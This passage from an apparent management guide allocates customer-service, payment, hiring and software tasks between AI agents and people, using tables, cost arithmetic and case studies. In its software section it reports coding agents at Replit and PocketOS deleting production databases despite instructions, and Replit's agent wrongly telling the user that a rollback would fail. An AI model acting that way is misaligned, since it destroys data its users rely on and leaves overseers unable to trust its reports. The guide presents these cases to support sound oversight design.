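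Finally, the company has to check that it has enough people to place orders without the agent. Placing all 1,000 orders by hand, at 12 minutes each, would take 200 hours a month. If two buyers could each free up 30 hours, they could place only 300. That would cover the 250 urgent orders for food and cleaning supplies, provided the hotels could manage without new towels and furniture for a while. If they couldn't, the company would need temporary staff who already knew the work, or standing orders with its suppliers.

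If the company fails these tests, it should train more people or give the agent fewer orders until its staff can cope without it. A backup agent from another supplier would help during an outage, but would be much less useful if the company had withdrawn the first agent because its buyers could no longer tell good orders from bad ones.

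## The procedure applied to four business functions

The four tables below are worked examples, each for an imaginary company whose agent has passed its tests and whose software enforces the agent's limits. Several reasons apply to most steps, but the tables give only the deciding one. A company with different customers, laws or test results could reasonably fill in the tables differently.

### Customer service

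The online shop might divide its customer service like this:

| Step | Who performs it | Deciding reason | Oversight | Accountable owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about orders and policies | Agent | Low ambiguity: the answer is in the order record or the published policy | Staff review a sample | Customer service manager |
| Grant a refund of up to £100 | Agent | Low stakes: the payment tool caps each sum and the daily total | Hard limits; staff review a sample | Refunds manager |
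| Refuse a refund, or pay more than £100 | Person, with evidence from the agent | High ambiguity: experienced staff disagree about wear and tear | A second person hears appeals | Refunds manager |
| Answer a complaint | Person, using the agent's draft | High ambiguity: a fair remedy depends on what happened | Prior approval of each reply | Complaints manager |
| Notice that a customer may be vulnerable | Agent, fixed rules and the customer herself | High stakes: a missed sign can leave her without help | Escalation by rule or doubt; regular tests | Customer service manager |
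| Help a vulnerable customer | Trained person | High stakes: bad advice could harm her health or finances | A senior colleague is on call | Customer service manager |

The hardest step is noticing that a customer is vulnerable, meaning illness, bereavement, debt or something similar makes her more likely to come to harm. She may write only that she needs her £80 back by Friday. If the agent treats this as routine and tells her that refunds take ten days, the trained person never sees the message.

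Suppose 40 of the shop's 2,000 conversations a month involve a vulnerable customer. The agent recognises 32 of them and wrongly hands over 5% of the other conversations. Staff then receive 130 conversations, and eight vulnerable customers get no help. If the shop tells the agent to act on weaker signs, it might recognise 38 of the 40 but hand over 15% of the rest. Staff would then receive 332 conversations. At six minutes per conversation, reaching six more vulnerable customers takes staff another 20 hours a month.

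Reviewing conversations afterwards is a poor way to find the eight customers the agent missed. They are among 1,870 conversations that never reached staff, so a random sample of 100 has only a 35% chance of including any of them. The shop would learn more by testing the agent on messages based on past cases. It should also show every customer an easy way to reach a person, so that customers don't have to rely on the agent to notice when they need one.

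Klarna, a Swedish payments company, automated heavily for more than a year before promising customers that they could always speak to a person. Its AI assistant handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, early in 2024, and Klarna claimed the assistant could do the work of 700 representatives. CX Dive reported that the company also laid off workers and paused hiring. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. Klarna began recruiting people for a flexible, remote service team.

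The reversal was partial. When Klarna announced it, the assistant was handling two-thirds of enquiries, the same share as at the start. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance service agents. Siemiatkowski also said he wanted the new team to replace thousands of outsourced workers.

Klarna reported response times 82% better than before the launch and 25% fewer repeat issues, but these figures wouldn't have revealed the drop in quality. A fast answer can be wrong, and a customer may stop writing because she gave up rather than because the assistant solved her problem. The shop should therefore also count how many refusals people overturn and how many customers ask for a person but fail to reach one.

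Klarna has continued to expand its use of AI. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time jobs and had saved $60 million, according to Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025). Klarna's results for the last quarter of 2025 show headcount down 49% since 2022, although that figure may not capture changes among outsourced staff. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports that the company has resumed recruiting people for complex cases. In November 2026, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* announced a personal assistant that will shop, book and handle returns for customers, but will ask them to approve the email replies it drafts.

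Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged how many people it still needed. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bot triages incoming calls (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). On 21 August the bank reversed the decision, and it confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to call the roles redundant. It said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". A spokesperson quoted by the Cootamundra Herald apologised and said the bank should have been more thorough.

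That explanation is too vague to show what the bank overlooked. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* reports that calls increased after the launch, which would explain the need for staff, though the bot may not have caused the increase. The bank offered staff the choice of keeping their roles, moving to another job or leaving voluntarily, so some of the 45 may have left despite the reversal. All of this dates from August 2025 and doesn't show how the bank staffs its phone lines in late 2026.

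A company can make this mistake even if its agent works well. Suppose a shop receives 2,000 easy enquiries that take staff five minutes each and 1,000 hard ones that take 20 minutes each. If an agent handles all the easy ones, it deals with two-thirds of the enquiries but saves only a third of the staff's time. The shop should measure the remaining work through at least one busy period before it cuts any jobs.

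Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, introduced its chatbot in a way that was easier to reverse. IBTimes UK reports that the chatbot handles about 47% of enquiries, and that Ingka retrained many of the 8,500 affected workers as interior design advisers instead of dismissing them. If the chatbot had disappointed customers, Ingka would still have had staff who knew the old work.

### Supplier payments

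The hotel group receives about 1,000 invoices a month and five requests to change a supplier's bank details. It might allocate the steps as follows:

| Step | Who performs it | Deciding reason | Oversight | Accountable owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match invoices to orders and delivery notes | Agent or ordinary software | Low ambiguity: the figures agree or they don't | A bookkeeper reviews a sample | Accounts manager |
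| Explain a mismatch | Bookkeeper, using the agent's proposal | High ambiguity: the delivery note may be wrong, or the invoice | The accounts manager reviews large differences | Accounts manager |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Person; the agent cannot edit them | Low reversibility: money sent to a fraudster may never come back | A second employee approves the change | Finance director |
| Prepare the list of payments | Agent | High reversibility: the list moves no money until somebody releases it | A person checks it before release | Accounts manager |
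| Release the money | Person who did not change any bank details | Accountability: separation of duties requires two people | Prior approval; the bank enforces limits | Finance director |
| Compare suppliers' statements with payments | Agent | Low stakes: the agent can read records but not change them | A bookkeeper investigates differences | Accounts manager |

Changing a supplier's bank details needs more human control than matching does, even though matching is 200 times as frequent and few people would call a minute of typing difficult.

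Suppose the agent matches 1% of invoices wrongly and each mistake costs £60 on average, because suppliers usually correct an overpayment on their next invoice. The expected loss is 60p an invoice. A bookkeeper on £20 an hour who spends three minutes checking each match costs £1 an invoice, so checking them all would cost more than it saved even if she caught every mistake.

Suppose a fraudster persuades the company to change the bank details it holds for its linen supplier, which it pays £12,000 a month. The supplier complains after two payments fail to arrive, and by then the company has lost £24,000. A 20-minute check of each request costs about £6.70. If the check always exposes a false request, it pays for itself as long as more than one request in 3,600 is false. If it exposes only half of them, more than one in 1,800 must be false.

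Bank changes are also rare, which makes the agent harder to test on them. After one month without a serious matching error, the 3/*n* rule supports an error rate below 0.3%. A year of bank changes provides only 60 cases, so even if the agent handles them all correctly, the company cannot rule out an error rate just under 5%. All 60 requests may have been genuine, in which case the agent has not been tested on fraud. And a fraudster, unlike a careless supplier, will keep rewording a false request until a person or the agent accepts it.

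The person making the change should phone the supplier on a number that the company held before the request arrived. She should take the number from the supplier's record, not the agent's summary, since the agent may have copied one from the fraudulent email. The payment system can then hold the first payment to the new account for a week. These precautions will delay payments to some honest suppliers, so the company should warn suppliers in advance.

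Software can do some of the checking, because some banks can confirm whether the name on an account matches the intended recipient. The company should use that service if it has it. But a fraudster may have opened an account in a very similar name, so a person should still make the phone call, which draws on evidence that the fraudster probably doesn't control. That is a better reason for involving a person than the belief that people are harder to fool, since people fall for false requests too.

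One New Zealand made its chief financial officer the accountable owner of an agent that reconciles financial records. Sebastian and colleagues report that a finance leader who worked within the AI and data team developed the agent and looked after it day to day with the engineers. Under this arrangement, the owner has the authority to stop the agent, and the finance leader has enough time to understand it. However, the owner may hear about problems only from the person who built the agent. The hotel group could avoid this by having a bookkeeper outside the project select the sample and report the results directly to the finance director.

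### Hiring and dismissal

Suppose the hotel group needs a receptionist and receives 400 applications. In this table, the law and the company's own rules reserve more of the work for people:

| Step | Who performs it | Deciding reason | Oversight | Accountable owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write and place the advertisement | Agent drafts; hiring manager approves | High reversibility: the manager can change the draft before anyone sees it | Prior approval | Hiring manager |
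| Check fixed requirements | Agent | Low ambiguity: an applicant can work nights or cannot | A recruiter checks a sample of rejections | Recruiter |
| Choose whom to interview | Person, with the agent's summaries available later | High stakes: applicants lose a chance of work and seldom learn why | A second person reads some rejected applications | Hiring manager |
| Interview | Person; the agent arranges times | High ambiguity: the same answer can impress one interviewer and worry another | Two interviewers score separately | Hiring manager |
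| Decide whom to hire | Person | Accountability: someone must be able to defend the choice | A second manager reads the reasons | Hiring manager |
| Explain a rejection | Agent drafts from the manager's notes; manager approves | Accountability: the reasons must be the ones she acted on | Prior approval | Hiring manager |
| Dismiss an employee | Person | Law and accountability | A second manager hears the employee's account | Head of human resources |

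The choice of whom to interview can settle most of the hiring decision, even though the final choice seems to be the step that most needs a person. If an agent ranks the 400 applicants and the manager interviews the top ten, the agent has already rejected 390 people before she chooses among the rest.

Suppose 80 of the applicants have a gap in their employment, perhaps because they were raising children or recovering from an illness. If gaps made no difference, about two of the ten interviewees would come from this group. But the agent treats continuous employment as a sign of reliability and ranks all 80 below tenth place. Even if the manager then treated every interviewee fairly and kept careful notes, nobody with a gap could get the job.

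The ranking may also sway her choice among the ten, so she should not see the agent's scores until she has recorded her own.

Before the agent ranks the applicants, a person has to decide what the job requires and which facts the agent must ignore. She also has to review the cut-off while rejected applicants can still get an interview. This is feasible when hiring one receptionist. If the check of fixed requirements leaves 160 applications and each takes three minutes to read, the manager can read them all in eight hours. She can then use the agent's summaries to check whether she missed anything.

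A hotel chain with 20,000 applications would need 1,000 hours to do the same. It could let the agent rank the applications, then have people read all those near the cut-off and a random sample of the rest. Suppose ten of 390 rejected applicants would have been strong candidates. A recruiter who reads 40 of the 390 at random has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. Finding one may reveal that the ranking is faulty, but the other strong candidates remain rejected unless the company corrects the criteria and starts again.

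The company should also interview a few applicants whom the agent ranked low. Otherwise it will see only how highly ranked applicants perform, and can't learn whether the people it turned away would have done better. These interviews take time and often don't lead to a hire, so a small employer may reasonably decide not to have the agent rank applicants.

Courts may examine the earlier steps in an employer's decision as well as the last one. The SCHUFA judgment and *Mobley v. Workday* both concerned systems used before the final decision, though neither ruling settled how much a manager must read before rejecting someone.

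People also screen applications badly at times, since a tired recruiter may spend only ten seconds on the 150th, while an agent can at least apply the same criteria to every one. The company should compare how well recruiters and the agent screen past applications, and check separately whether each rejects qualified people from some groups more often than others. If the agent does better on both, the company should give it a larger part in the screening, but the manager must still choose the criteria and answer for them.

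If an agent has to explain a rejection without knowing why the manager rejected someone, it may produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the manager's choice. This risk is easy to miss because the task seems to involve only writing a polite letter. The manager should record her reasons when she decides, and the agent should use only those.

A list can narrow a manager's choice of whom to dismiss in the same way. Suppose an agent lists the ten receptionists with the most complaints against them. Night staff deal with more drunk guests, so they fill most of the list. A manager who investigates only those ten may judge each case carefully but never look at a day receptionist who is rude to everyone. She should decide how to allow for shifts before the agent compiles the list, and hear the employee's account before she reads the agent's summary.

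### Software operations

The hotel group's developers maintain its booking website. They use two systems, the live one that guests depend on, called production, and a separate copy for trying out changes, called staging.

| Step | Who performs it | Deciding reason | Oversight | Accountable owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write code | Agent | High reversibility: the version history keeps the old code, and nothing is live yet | An automated reviewer checks risky commands | Lead developer |
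| Test in staging | Agent | High reversibility: developers can rebuild the copy | Hard limits block access to production | Lead developer |
| Approve the code | Person | High ambiguity: code can pass its tests and still do the wrong thing | A developer reads each change | Lead developer |
| Release the code | Ordinary software, a few users at a time | High reversibility: it can return to the previous version | Live monitoring with an automatic stop | Operations manager |
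| Correct production data | Agent writes the correction; ordinary software runs it | Low reversibility: new bookings soon depend on the changed data | A person approves it after a trial on a copy | Reservations manager |
| Delete production data or backups | Person; the agent has no permission | Low reversibility: the company may have no other copy | Two people approve; the system delays the deletion | Operations manager |

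An agent can have a lot of freedom in the first step because its output is only a proposal. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. The agent had worked until 5 a.m., which would have been impossible if somebody had needed to approve each command. His team gives agents overnight work when the result is clearly measurable.

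The difficult step is changing production data. In the Replit incident of July 2025, an agent assigned to development work had access to the production database of a project by Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin said he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. It deleted the database anyway. The development and production databases were not separated. Separating them would have protected the production data whether or not the agent followed the instruction.

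Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, although the agent had told him a rollback would not work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company introduced automatic separation between the two databases, improved its rollback system and began developing a mode in which the agent can only plan.

The Stack reports that Replit's rollback affects the whole development environment, including later edits, database changes and the record of the conversation with the agent. A company that recovers by restoring yesterday's copy may therefore have to redo today's work.

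A similar deletion in 2026 affected many more people. PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings and payments. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in staging when it deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

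In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, describes customers arriving on a Saturday morning to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Some new customers were still paying for accounts that had disappeared from the database.

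The agent had used an access token, a kind of password for software, from Railway, the company that hosted the database. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. It adds that Railway held deletions requested through the dashboard for 48 hours, but immediately carried out those that a program requested through the company's API, the interface for software.

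Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with narrower permissions. Crane wrote that customers had been asking for them for years and that Railway had not provided them. Abdelwahab says that tokens limited to a single project already existed, but admits that the process for creating one did not make the choice clear. Both have an interest in who is blamed. Either account gives other companies reason to test what a token can do before storing it anywhere an agent can read it, because its name or original purpose may be misleading.

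Railway did recover the data, from separate disaster backups. Tom's Hardware reports that the restoration was apparently complete. In a statement carried by 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Railway's chief executive said the company had changed the API to delay deletions. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting the backups too. But more than a day after the deletion, Crane still did not know whether recovery was possible, and data that is eventually restored can still be unavailable when a customer at the rental desk needs it.

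The new 48-hour delay would probably have prevented nearly all of this harm, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of discovering the loss. The delay would help much less with a mistake that nobody noticed quickly. If an agent moved 2% of bookings by one day, the website would keep working, and the company might find out only when guests arrived on the wrong date. The table therefore requires a trial on a copy before any correction to live data. The reservations manager can compare some bookings before and after the trial, and ordinary software can count how many records changed.

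Both agents also broke written rules. According to Crane, Cursor's instructions prohibited unrequested destructive commands, and his project had its own safety rules. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* notes that he still blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. That seems right as a guide to prevention, because hard limits are safer than instructions.

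Neither agent was a reliable source about its own incident. Replit's agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered. The PocketOS agent wrote a confession that it had guessed instead of checking. This may be accurate, but a model can write a convincing explanation of its action without any record of what caused it. After a deletion, staff should stop the agent and get the facts from the system's logs and the hosting company.

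### Which criteria decided, and where managers could differ

Ambiguity was the deciding factor in eight of the 25 steps, reversibility in another eight, stakes in five, and law or accountability in four. Ambiguity mattered in all four functions. Five of the eight steps decided by reversibility were in software, where the old version is often easy to keep. None were in customer service, because the shop had already capped the refunds its agent could make.

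These counts depend partly on how the tables divide the work and which reason they put first. The tables list changing bank details under reversibility, but a manager could just as well list it under stakes, since a false change matters mainly because it can misdirect so much money. Either way, the agent would not have permission to make the change. A disagreement about the label is worth settling only if it would affect who performs the step or how closely someone watches it.

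The shop's table assigns refund refusals to a person, but another manager could let the agent refuse small claims and rely on a quick, well-staffed appeal. The two managers could run both arrangements on similar claims for a month and count the customers under each who were owed a refund but did not get one.

Two lead developers might disagree about whether a person should read every code change. One might want this because tests miss errors. The other might let minor changes to the website's appearance go live after automated review, since the release software can restore the previous version in minutes and her developers could then concentrate on payments and bookings. They could compare the two methods by planting errors in the code and counting how many each one stops. Automated review may be enough for a change to a button's colour but not for a change to the button that charges a guest's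 card.

Measurements would settle fewer disagreements about hiring. Two managers could agree that an agent picks slightly better receptionists than their recruiters do, and that reading 20,000 applications takes recruiters 1,000 hours. One might still insist that a person read each application before rejecting it, because she thinks applicants are owed that. The other might spend the 1,000 hours interviewing more people.
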